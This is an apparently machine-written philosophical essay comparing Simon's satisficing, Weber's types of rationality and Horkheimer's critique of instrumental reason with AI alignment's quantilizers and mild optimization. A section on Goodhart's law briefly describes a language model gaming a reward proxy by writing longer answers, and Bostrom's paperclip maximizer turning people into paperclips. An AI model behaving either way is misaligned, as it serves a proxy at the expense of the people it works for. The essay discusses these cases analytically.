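# Mild optimization, quantilization and satisficing: a different kind of reason, or maximizing under a limit?

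## Maximizing, its limits, and the question of degree or kind

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing it to the extreme. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but the idea is older. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described people and firms as satisficers, which stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Satisficing and more recent forms of mild optimization seem to depart from the standard picture of rational choice, in which an agent takes the best option it has. How far they depart from it is disputed. A satisficer may reason differently from a maximizer, or it may reason the same way and stop earlier.

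### Maximizing

The standard picture has an exact form, expected utility theory. The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly an agent prefers it or, on some readings, for how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

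A maximizer chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Add a light raincoat as a third option, and the sums come out like this:

| Option | Utility if it rains (0.6) | Utility if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
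|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Take the raincoat | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

A maximizer takes the raincoat because it is the best choice on average, even though it is never the best choice once the weather is known. An umbrella is better in rain, and carrying nothing is better in dry weather.

These numbers show more than an order of preference. In the encyclopedia's original example, where the only choice is whether to take an umbrella, being dry and unburdened is worth 10, being dry with an umbrella 5 and being wet 0. If the values change to 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the better choice changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it. A maximizer therefore needs a scale that measures how much better one outcome is than another and that includes everything at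 stake.

Much of the case for maximizing expected utility rests on theorems about preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. The first theorem for gambles with objective probabilities, such as lotteries with known odds, came from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. It applies to any agent that can compare any two gambles, whose preferences never run in a circle and satisfy two further conditions on how it treats mixtures of gambles. For such an agent, there is a utility function for which it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem describes only the pattern of the agent's preferences, and the agent may never compute an average. Decision theorists disagree about whether utility is a real quantity or only a convenient way to represent preferences.

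Artificial intelligence research adopted the same rule in a simpler form. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call "arg max" the simplest model of optimization. It takes a function that scores every action and returns the action with the highest score. They add that most optimization is some variant of this.

### Means and ends

Maximizing is one theory of means-end reasoning, or instrumental rationality, and may not be the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and a means can be suitable without being the best. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there is not obviously incoherent if she declines to fly, since she could also go by ship. She is incoherent if she still intends to go, believes she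 will get there only if she intends to take a particular step, and refuses to intend that step.

Some philosophers nevertheless think that means-end rationality just is maximizing expected utility. On this view, anyone who knowingly takes less than the best is either making a mistake or maximizing something that an observer has overlooked. If the view is wrong, an agent could reason from ends to means without maximizing.

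The German sociologist Max Weber draws a different distinction. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), he sorts social action into four types. One is driven by habit, another by emotion, and the other two are rational. In purposive-rational action (*zweckrational*), a person weighs the end, the means and the side effects, and compares possible ends with one another. In value-rational action (*wertrational*), a person acts from a conscious belief that some conduct is valuable for its own sake, whether or not it is likely to succeed. Weber's examples include people who follow duty, honor or a religious call regardless of the consequences for themselves.

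Weber also describes two ways a purposive actor can settle conflicts between ends. He may consult his absolute values, in which case only his choice of means is purposive. Or he may take his wants as given, arrange them on a scale of urgency, and satisfy them as far as possible in that order. Weber links this second procedure to the economists' principle of marginal utility, and the scale closely resembles a utility function. From the purposive point of view, Weber says, absolute values are always irrational, because the more completely a person is devoted to one, the less the consequences influence him.

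*Max Weber's Types of Rationality* (Kalberg, 1980) reports that Weber thought a sacrifice offered to win a god's favor was "identical in form" to a businessman's calculation of the most efficient route to profit, though the ends and the beliefs behind them differ. None of this implies that modern people are cleverer.

### Goodhart's law and the appeal of weaker optimizers

The walker in the example knows what she wants. Problems start when an agent maximizes a number that is only a stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, in its familiar wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in the context of monetary economics, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the remark from there through Keith Hoskin's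 reformulation to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it.

The law covers several mechanisms, and Demski and Garrabrant describe four. The mildest is statistical. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that is worse than its height suggested, because height and skill are only imperfectly correlated. The second is causal. The measure and the goal may share a cause, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers also tend to be long, a system that scores answers may come to reward length, and optimizing for the score then produces longer answers that are no better. Third, harder optimization can take the search outside the ordinary cases in which people checked the measure, and the measure may then stop tracking the goal without warning.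 Fourth, a large enough space of options will include some strategies that actively manipulate the measure.

How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the damage is slight. If they follow a power law, huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so. If this tail is also thicker than the tail of the goal itself, then among the top values of M a higher score goes with a *lower* value of G, so optimizing harder past that point makes things worse. Goodhart's law therefore gives a strong reason to optimize weakly where large errors are possible and nobody knows where they lie, but not in every case.

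Another remedy is to correct the measure. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a measure that is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, while the true values mostly differ by far less. A naive maximizer would pick overestimated options. An estimator that accounts for the noise can remove nearly all of it and then optimize as before. But such corrections often require too much computation, and they work only if the agent's assumptions about the errors are sound. Those assumptions are hard to trust when an enormous search has selected a plan because it looks good under them.

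The best-known illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. It does this because its goal leaves out everything else people care about, not because it miscalculates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, which announces work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a more everyday case, a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash. In both cases, a designer could try to write down everything the goal omits, or could instead build an agent that pursues its goal less intensely. There are three main designs for such an agent.

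A satisficer searches until it finds an option that meets a set standard, its aspiration level, and takes that option. If the walker's standard is an expected utility of 4.5 and she thinks of the umbrella first, she takes it without considering the raincoat.

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of actions with probabilities that its designers presume to be fairly safe, such as what a person might do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. If the three rainy-day options are equally likely and the fraction is two-thirds, it picks the raincoat or the umbrella with equal probability.

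A bounded optimizer runs the best program its machine can run in its environment. That program may leave the raincoat out of consideration if the effort of assessing it outweighs the likely benefit.

MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise, but the two procedures differ more than that suggests. A quantilizer has to rank its options before choosing one that may not be the best, while a satisficer only has to check whether the option it is considering is good enough.

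### What would make it a difference in kind

A difference of degree changes how hard an agent optimizes but not the structure of its reasoning. For example, it might search for an hour instead of a week, or accept a result within 10 percent of the best instead of within 1 percent. A difference of kind changes that structure: what the agent has to compare, what gives it a reason to stop, or what part its ends play in the reasoning. Weber says averages are precise only where action varies in degree but not in quality, and that motives that differ in quality have no true average. For example, we can average the hours two shoppers spend comparing prices, but not the motives of a shopper and a pilgrim.

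Behavior alone doesn't show whether an agent is maximizing under a limit or reasoning in a different way. The social theorist Jon Elster, in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), points out that the same act of revenge can be an outburst of feeling, a calculated deterrent or the fulfillment of a duty. He criticizes Weber for identifying an action as rational if it matches what a rational person would have done, because its rationality depends on how it came about. The walker with her umbrella may likewise have miscalculated, judged further thought a waste of daylight, or wanted only to stay reasonably dry. The tests, of which three matter most, therefore have to examine how a choice was made.

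One test is whether the procedure must rank its options on a single scale. If it can work without one, it differs from maximizing in structure. Expected utility theory requires a single scale because it assigns every outcome a real number, which makes all outcomes comparable. Critics point to choices such as a career in the military or as a priest, where neither seems better and yet they do not seem equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher military salary would tip the balance, but it does not. Value-rational action also challenges the single scale. Elster models it by giving one value absolute priority, so that no quantity of anything else can make up for its loss. Such an agent can still order its options, but it allows no trade-offs against that value, and ordinary real-valued utility cannot represent the ordering in general.

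Another test is whether the limit on optimizing is only a means to some further end. In the standard account of rational choice that Elster lays out, a rational agent gathers an optimal amount of information and then acts, though Elster leaves open the important question of whether anyone can know what amount is optimal. A doctor who orders too many tests may lose the patient, just as a general may lose a battle by waiting for perfect intelligence. Stopping early is then part of doing as well as one can, so the limit is part of maximizing. By contrast, someone may refuse to kill because he believes killing is wrong, and give no weight to the bad consequences he sees in refusing. His limit serves no further end. For a machine, the answer depends on whose end is meant. A quantilizer need not represent the purpose of its limit, but its designers put the limit there because they feared what a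 maximizer would do, so for them it is plainly a means.

The last test is whether the procedure can judge an end by reasons. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, list among the main questions of their subject whether the norms of practical reasoning allow critical reflection on ends or are exclusively instrumental. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Theories that tie reasons to desires stay fairly close to Hume's view, because on them reflecting on one's ultimate ends is mostly finding out what one wants. Theories that tie reasons to value allow the further question of whether the thing is worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. His attitudes fit together perfectly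 if he presses the button, but on a value-based theory it is presumably still false that he ought to press it.

An agent passes this test only if it can judge its ends, which means being able to reject an end because the reasons for it are bad. A satisficer that lowers its standard after a long and fruitless search has adjusted an end without finding anything wrong with the old one. Weber's purposive actor compares his ends with one another, but he may only be consulting a list of wants that he never questions.

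A procedure may pass one of these tests and fail another, so "degree or kind?" need not have a single answer even for a single design. Four positions compete over the answer:

- Simon's view is that satisficing is a new procedure, in the service of a reason that remains instrumental.
- The Frankfurt School, the group of social theorists around Max Horkheimer, locates the fault in the form of reason, in its silence about which ends are reasonable, so that using it less intensely does not cure it.
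- A third camp holds that mild optimizers are maximizers under a limit, and that the limit is one more thing for the calculation to take into account.
- Against this, some philosophers hold that aiming for enough is a real departure from maximizing, because a person can rationally decline the better option with no further end in view.

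## Simon's view: satisficing is a new procedure for an instrumental reason

Herbert Simon's objection to maximizing began with how much it requires a person to know. The textbook "economic man" knows his options and their consequences, has a stable order of preference, and can calculate which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace him with "a choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability." The paper contains almost the whole theory of satisficing but doesn't use the word, which Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, dates to a 1956 article. Daston (2015), in *Simon and the Sirens*, traces "bounded rationality," Simon's name for rational choice under limited knowledge and computing power, to his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

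### Looking for a satisfactory outcome

Simon keeps the ingredients of the standard theory: a set of options, the outcomes that may follow each, and a pay-off for every outcome. He adds the smaller set of options that the agent considers. He also counts the agent's limits among the conditions it has to adapt to. A limit on how much an animal can compute restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does.

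Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform the computations that maximizing requires in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his own alternative rested on casual observation, and he did not suggest that people always choose that way.

His first simplification is to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The boundary is the seller's aspiration level, a term from psychology. The agent then searches in two steps:

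1. Find a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Find an option whose possible outcomes all lie in that set.

An agent that finds such an option can stop, because more information could not improve a pay-off that is already 1. It also needs very little information to find one. A chess player playing White might look for a clearly won position ten moves ahead and pick a move that leads there if Black replies in a certain way. She then checks Black's other replies, and if one of them spoils the win, she tries another move. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are a small test, but he later pointed to studies in which expert players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving.

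When some option guarantees a satisfactory outcome, this agent can be described as a maximizer with a crude utility function, which assigns 1 to satisfactory outcomes and 0 to all others. The guaranteed option has an expected utility of 1, and no option can have more. The description fails when no option is safe. Suppose one buyer has a 90 percent chance of paying the $15,000 and another has a 60 percent chance. The maximizer would choose the first buyer, but Simon's rule selects neither, so the seller has to look for a third or lower her standard.

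Simon saw people do something similar. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he had given them, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on luck. This is only informal evidence, and Simon himself called it "crude empiricism."

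The two steps do not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If there are several, the agent takes the first it finds. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so if the search keeps failing, some option eventually becomes good enough. Simon calls this principle vague, and it does not specify how fast the level should move. An agent can also respond to failure by considering a wider set of options. Simon says that more persistent agents widen the search more and lower the standard less.

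### Oranges and apples

Simon departs further from expected utility theory when the agent cares about several things instead of one. Expected utility theory requires a complete ordering of pay-offs, so Simon writes that "the classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples." A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, but have no common scale for measuring them. A committee has the same difficulty when its members want different things.

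Simon's solution is to give each value its own standard. The pay-off becomes a list of numbers, V₁, V₂ and so on, and an outcome is satisfactory if every number on the list reaches its minimum:

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

Suppose a job seeker wants a salary of at least $60,000, a climate she rates at least 5 out of 10, and work she rates at least 6. A job that pays $62,000, with a climate of 6 and work of 7, passes. A job that pays $95,000, with a climate of 4 and work of 9, fails because of the climate. She only has to check each job against her three minimums, whereas a maximizer would have to decide how much money makes up for a worse climate.

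In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalls meeting the problem long before he had a formula for it, in a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and, as far as he could tell, agreed on their objectives, but they argued continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other. They couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what an extra dollar did in either use, and the two managers had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green oasis in a gray city, and the other saw it as a place where children played together with adults to guide them.

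This is the best evidence for a difference in kind, because the job seeker's procedure works without a single scale, at least while her search succeeds. If no job passes, she has to lower one of her minimums, and Simon's rule does not specify which. She must then decide whether she would rather accept a worse climate or less pleasant work, the comparison she had been able to avoid. Under the rule, she also rejects the $95,000 job over a single point of climate, which many people would think foolish. She lowers her standards under pressure, unlike Weber's value-rational actor, who holds to a duty whatever the consequences.

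### Selling a house

Simon himself raises an objection to the two-valued pay-off. Prices of $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, but surely a rational seller prefers $25,000. One of his replies is that utility may flatten out so quickly above some price that two values are a fair approximation to it. Another is that the seller may never face the two prices together, because offers often come one after another and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next.

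Neither reply makes it rational to take $16,000 when $25,000 is also on offer. In Simon's model, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. She settles for an acceptable price because she does not know what she will be offered tomorrow.

How high should her acceptance price be? In an appendix, Simon derives the best answer for a seller who knows the odds. On any given day, it equals the price she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets the best acceptance prices from then on. With one offer a day, this comes to

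d(i) = E[max(y, d(i + 1))],

where d(i) is the acceptance price on day i, y is the next day's offer and E stands for the expected value. If there is a last day on which she will take whatever she can get, she can work backward from it.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller cannot go back to an offer after refusing it.

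- On day three she takes any offer, which will be $15,000 on average.
- On day two she should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Half of the possible offers are higher, and these average $17,500. Reaching day two is worth ½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250.
- On day one she should therefore hold out for $16,250. She has a 37.5 percent chance of getting it, and the offers that reach it average $18,125. Her expected price over the three days is 0.375 × $18,125 + 0.625 × $16,250, or about $16,953.

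Once the seller has her three prices, she only has to compare each offer with one of them. But to compute the prices, she needs what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the probability of every offer on every remaining day, which a real seller rarely has. Simon expects her to use a "more bumbling kind of rationality" instead. She would assume some price at which she can certainly sell in the end, start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

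The table shows what the bumbling costs by giving the expected sale price for five rules in two markets, the one described above and a weaker one in which offers are spread evenly between $8,000 and $14,000.

| Acceptance prices on days one, two and three | Offers of $10,000–$20,000 | Offers of $8,000–$14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer on day one | $15,000 | $11,000 |
| $15,000, $15,000, any | $16,875 | $11,000 |
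| $15,000, $12,000, any | $16,650 | $11,667 |
| $16,250, $15,000, any (best for the stronger market) | $16,953 | $11,000 |
| $11,750, $11,000, any (best for the weaker market) | $15,801 | $12,172 |

In the stronger market, a seller who sticks to $15,000 for two days without calculating anything earns only $78 less than she would with the best rule. If the market is weaker than she believed, the calculated prices earn no more than taking the first offer would have. Lowering the standard to $12,000 after a disappointing first day recovers some of the loss, though the same habit costs her about $300 in the stronger market. A maximizer could also learn from disappointing offers, but to do it properly she would have to start with a probability for each state the market might be in, which requires her to know more than before.

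The example supports Simon's case that satisficing is practical, but it is weaker evidence that satisficing is a different kind of reasoning, since the two sellers want the same thing and one of them knows more. Simon concedes that if pay-offs and the costs of search were measurable on one scale, there would be an optimal degree of persistence. In the Nobel lecture he adds that, in the long run, a moving aspiration level might be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. George Stigler and other economists came to treat search as this kind of optimal choice. Simon replies that the agent generally doesn't know these costs and has no weights for comparing several values.

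Simon put it more bluntly in a 1958 reply to the political scientist Edward Banfield, which Spender quotes: "men satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize." On that account, agents limit their optimizing only because their abilities are limited, and a cleverer agent would need to limit it less. This fits the house seller well but the job seeker less well, because more computing power would not tell her how many dollars a mild winter is worth. Simon lists missing weights and missing information together as limits on what the agent knows and can do, but only the missing information is clearly something a better calculator could supply.

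### What to decide and how to decide

Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), tries to state more exactly how his theory differs from the economists'. Behavior is *substantively* rational when it is appropriate to given goals within given conditions. If someone wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, an observer who knows the prices and contents of the foods can work out what she should eat without knowing anything about her except that goal. Behavior is *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. To judge that, or to predict what a procedurally rational person will do, the observer has to know what information she has, how she pictures the situation and what she can infer.

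Simon explains in *Human Nature in Politics* (1985) that he took the terms "substantive" and "procedural" from constitutional law, where courts can judge fairness by the result itself or by the procedure that led to it. The choice is unfortunate for readers who know Weber, because he uses "substantive rationality" in nearly the opposite sense. Weber means judging economic life by ultimate values, such as equality, and he contrasts this with the formal rationality of exact calculation. Simon means only finding the best way to reach given goals, which is much closer to what Weber calls formal rationality.

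The gap between Simon's two kinds of rationality widens as problems get harder. A traveling salesman could find the shortest route through a number of cities by listing every route, but with 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. Since 1976, better methods have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, but Simon's point still holds. When nobody can compute the best answer with an acceptable amount of time and effort, telling people to choose it is useless, and a theory of rational choice has to become a theory of good procedures for finding good answers. Chess programs, for example, now beat every human player by searching selectively, although they have not solved the game.

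People don't always maximize even when the arithmetic is trivial. Simon describes experiments in which subjects had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70 percent X and 30 percent O, with a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X would have been right 70 percent of the time, but subjects almost never did this. They looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70 percent of the time, which made them right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation. Looking for patterns is a sensible habit, but it was plainly a mistake here, judged by its results, because the sequence had none. A habit that forfeits rewards on so simple a task is not a good example of appropriate deliberation, and Simon does not present it as one.

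An economist can reply that procedural rationality is only optimization that also takes the effort of computing into account. Simon accepts that satisficing can be formally described this way, but he thinks the description misses the change in the task, from characterizing the best solution to devising a workable procedure for making reasonable choices.

Simon is right that identifying the best act and finding a good procedure for choosing one are different tasks, and that people who are good at one may be useless at the other. After the Second World War, economists who spent time inside large American companies found that businessmen needed a way to estimate what a dollar of advertising or research brought in, not advice to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. But we still judge a procedure by how well it serves the goals people bring to it. Simon calls computational mathematics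 a normative theory of procedural rationality, and it compares methods by how much computing time they take to solve a problem. He is therefore still evaluating means to ends, but the means he evaluates are procedures for choosing acts rather than the acts themselves.

### Optimizing in a small world

Simon's Nobel lecture describes two ways to make a hard decision manageable. People can simplify their picture of the world until they can compute the best choice in it, or they can keep a more realistic picture and look for a satisfactory choice. According to Simon, neither approach is better in general.

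Simon's example of simplifying comes from work he did with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on factory production. A company facing unpredictable orders can keep output steady by holding stock, but stock costs money. The best production level for each period is very hard to calculate, because each decision affects the next through the goods left over. The four assumed that all the costs were quadratic, so that, for instance, the cost of missing the ideal stock level grows with the square of the miss. The best decision then follows from a simple linear formula, and the company needs to know only the expected value of future sales. Nobody thought that real costs were exactly quadratic, but a formula that gives the best decision for the simplified problem will, with luck, give a good one for the real factory.

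Simon counts both approaches as satisficing, which makes satisficers harder to distinguish from maximizers. The walker who compares an umbrella, a raincoat and nothing, in only two kinds of weather, picks the option with the highest expected utility in a very small world. By Simon's standard, she may still be satisficing. A category this wide makes "people satisfice" hard to refute, since almost any calculation a person can finish leaves something out. The claim is more informative when it specifies how someone searches and what makes her stop.

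Market data are little help in deciding between the two descriptions. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, as the theory of utility maximization predicts. But Simon quotes Gary Becker, an economist friendly to that theory, who showed that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, predict the same thing, because a higher price changes what people can afford. Simon therefore wanted economists to watch decisions as people made them. He pointed out that some of his opponents were themselves satisficing when they called this unnecessary as long as the theory's predictions about whole markets were good enough.

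### Reason as an instrument

In his Stanford lectures, published in 1983 as *Reason in Human Affairs*, Simon turned from how people choose to what reason can do for them. He compares expected utility theory with his own theory, which he calls the behavioral model. In this model, a person buying a car thinks about cars, without weighing the purchase against next week's dinners and every possible future. She has a rough idea of her income and how much she drives, and she puts most of her effort into gathering facts and finding out what she likes. Emotions help by directing her attention. Simon acknowledges that the model does not guarantee consistent choices, since she may buy whichever of two acceptable cars she sees first.

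None of this changes Simon's view that reason is "wholly instrumental," a phrase from a passage that Smus quotes in his notes on the book, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*. At best, people can use reason to work out how to reach a goal, but not to decide which goal to pursue. Simon compares it to a mercenary because it can serve good goals or bad ones.

Simon argues that there are no conclusions without premises. To recommend an action, a person needs facts about the world and values to achieve. Nobody can derive the values from the facts alone, since a statement about what ought to happen never follows from statements about what does happen. Deriving them from other values only raises the question of where those values come from.

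Simon illustrates this by asking his audience to read Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. Most readers will reject its supposed facts, above all its claims about the causes of Europe's economic troubles. But if they accept those facts for the sake of argument, Simon says, they will find much of the Nazi program consistent with the goal of security and welfare for the German people, which few would object to in itself. They will still object to Hitler's values, because he cares only about a narrow group of people and holds that anything may be done to everyone else. Simon judges the book's reasoning to be no worse than that of most persuasive writing. He concludes that the main defense against Nazism was that other people had different values and different beliefs about the world, and that reason could not have been the main defense.

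The argument proves less than Simon concludes from it. It applies to facts as much as to values, because reasoning about facts also has to start from something unproved. Yet no one concludes that we can learn little about facts by reasoning. Simon does point out that people broadly agree on the rules for reasoning about facts but have failed for centuries to agree on rules for reasoning about values. This lack of agreement is a serious difficulty, but the logic of premises and conclusions does not show that it is permanent.

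Simon also leaves reason more to do than "wholly instrumental" suggests. Most of the goals that people state are not final. "Live within your income", for example, serves other goals, and a student may do well to borrow to finish a degree. Simon holds that people can argue about a value when pursuing it affects other values, when they acquired it during their lives, or when it serves a more final value. This covers most of what people argue about. A house seller who realizes that she wanted the money for a move she no longer intends to make has a reason to stop selling. That reason comes from another of her ends, so Simon's account allows for it.

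Simon can call reason an instrument without being committed to the view that satisficing is a form of maximizing. The two procedures can serve the same ends but work differently, since satisficing does not need a common scale for everything its user cares about. He does concede that neither procedure can be used to criticize a final end.

Max Horkheimer described reason in much the same way. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (Stewart, 1995) quotes him as saying that the essential work of reason "today" is to find means for whatever goals people adopt at a given time. He thought that reason had long meant understanding the ideas that were to serve as people's goals. Horkheimer therefore saw the restriction to means as a historical change, whereas Simon saw it as a fact of logic.

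## The Frankfurt School's view: the fault lies in the form of reason

The Frankfurt School grew out of the Institute of Social Research, which opened in Frankfurt in 1924 as a Marxist institute. Horkheimer became its director in 1930, and after the Gestapo seized its building in 1933 he re-established it at Columbia University in New York. In his essays of the 1930s he blamed the misery of the time on too little reason. He thought that people under capitalism looked after their own property with no regard for how their efforts fitted together, and that a planned economy would be more rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* traces how he came to think, by the 1940s, that something had gone wrong with reason itself.

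*Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) set out the argument in English for readers who knew little of the school. *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School* (Schmidt, 2007) recounts that the book drew a few reviews and then fell into obscurity. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1947) gave a much more difficult version in German and became the school's most famous work. Theodor Adorno was a philosopher and Horkheimer's closest collaborator in exile. The two use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in the widest sense, which they trace back as far as Homer.

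Simon published his model of satisficing eight years later, so neither book discusses it. But both describe reason much as he does, as a tool for reaching goals that come from somewhere else, and they present this as a disaster.

### Two concepts of reason

Horkheimer writes that an ordinary man, asked what reason is, will say that reasonable things are useful. Horkheimer calls this *subjective reason*, the ability to classify, infer and deduce, and so to fit means to purposes that a person more or less takes for granted. If she asks whether a purpose is reasonable, she is asking only whether it serves her interest, which in the end means her survival or that of the community she depends on.

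*Objective reason* is the older idea. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists thought that the world had a rational order in which human aims had their place. A person's life was reasonable to the degree that it fitted this order. Working out means to ends was a subordinate part of reason. Stewart describes using objective reason, in economists' terms, as trying to determine what preferences one ought to hold.

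Horkheimer does not treat the change from objective to subjective reason as a simple mistake. People had always used their own reasoning to attack superstition, and for a long time each attack replaced the old doctrine with a new one. The Pythagoreans' theory of numbers came out of myths about the stars, for example, and Plato's followers turned it into the theory of Ideas. But critics eventually attacked the Ideas in the same way.

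In *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture from December 1946, Horkheimer says that Voltaire held two views that could not last side by side. Voltaire wanted philosophy to consist of well-observed physics and useful trades, but he also believed that God had given people a principle of universal reason, as he had given feathers to birds, and that justice and pity came from it. Horkheimer reasons that anyone who stops believing in demons because science has no use for them will have trouble still believing in moral principles engraved on the human mind.

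The reason that survives this criticism has become *formal*. It consists of rules for ordering facts and calculating probabilities, and these rules work the same way on any subject. People still use the word "justice", and may even revere it, but they can no longer give a reason why justice is better than injustice. Horkheimer says that to a modern intellectual, the claim that justice is better sounds as meaningless as the claim that an egg is better than milk.

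### Comparing aims

If reason is purely subjective, people can argue about which of two aims is better only when both are means to a third, higher aim. Suppose a city council has to choose between a hospital and a concert hall. It can ask which would do more for the residents' well-being. If someone then asks why well-being should count for more than the city's fame, the council needs another aim that both of these serve. Eventually it reaches an aim that it cannot compare with anything. Horkheimer thinks that in practice this aim is self-preservation.

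Expected utility theory uses a utility function to compare every outcome with every other, but whether this helps depends on what utility is. If utility measures something good, such as happiness, then happiness is the third aim, and someone can ask why the council should pursue it. If utility only represents preferences, the function shows only that the council prefers the hospital, not why it should. Simon's job seeker needs no third aim as long as her search succeeds, but she can explain no better than a maximizer why she should want good pay or a mild climate at all.

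Horkheimer says in a footnote that Weber did not conceive of any rationality by which people could tell one end from another. On Weber's account, even the value-rational actor, who does his duty whatever the consequences, does not choose his absolute value by reason, though he may serve it consistently and with full awareness.

Horkheimer worried most about the political consequence. If a powerful economic group finds it useful to abolish majority rule and set up a dictatorship, and has a real chance of success, the only objection subjective reason allows is that the plan might endanger the group's own interests. Simon, discussing *Mein Kampf*, likewise fell back on people's values and beliefs. Horkheimer thought that values nobody can defend by reason offer no guarantee against tyranny.

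This is a reason to hope that there is more to reason than subjective reason, but it doesn't prove it. There may be no argument that would convince a successful dictator. Horkheimer's example of Bertrand Russell is stronger. Russell denied that ethical judgments can be true or false and yet wrote, "What is horrible I will see as horrible." Horkheimer credits him with "the courage of inconsistency." If even a philosopher as rigorous as Russell cannot talk about cruelty the way his theory requires, there may be something wrong with the theory. Russell's defenders can answer that a person can detest and fight cruelty without thinking that his detestation is true.

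### Saving thought

Simon's agents, such as his chess player and his house seller, save thought wherever they can. This sounds like the kind of reason Horkheimer had already attacked in *The End of Reason*, a wartime essay that came before both books. He sums up what remains of reason as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends, thinking as an energy-conserving operation." Even dictators appeal to this kind of reason, he adds, meaning that they have the most tanks and that other people should be rational enough to yield.

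A satisficer fits only half of the description. It doesn't seek the optimum, but it saves far more energy than a maximizer that tries to compare every option. If the fault lay in saving thought, satisficing would be worse than maximizing.

*Eclipse of Reason* suggests that Horkheimer would not go that far. He discusses the "intellectual economy" of mathematics, in which people carry out complicated operations on symbols without thinking through every step the symbols stand for, and he grants that industry could not expand without such shortcuts. He objects to treating all thinking this way, so that a concept becomes a labor-saving device and nobody considers what it means. A bank clerk can safely work out the interest on a loan from a formula she could not derive, but a judge who uses "justice" as shorthand for whatever the courts decide has no way to ask whether the courts are just.

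The chess player's shortcut is like the clerk's. She has a clear purpose, and she would learn nothing about whether chess is worth playing by examining another million sequences. The Frankfurt School's criticism applies to Simon's agents because, on his account, reason plays no part in setting their final ends, however much they think. Saving thought would not be enough to make it apply.

Horkheimer has a further worry about economy and time. In *The End of Reason*, he says that the modern worker needs to react quickly and correctly, and has no use for quietly considering different possibilities, which takes leisure. Without leisure there can be no philosophy. Satisficing could make this better or worse, and Simon's theory does not settle which. A woman who buys the first acceptable car has a free afternoon, and she might spend it thinking about how she wants to live or making six more quick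 decisions. Horkheimer offers no rule for when to stop thinking about ends, though anyone who thinks about them has to stop somewhere, usually with some good arguments still unexamined.

### Making unlike things comparable

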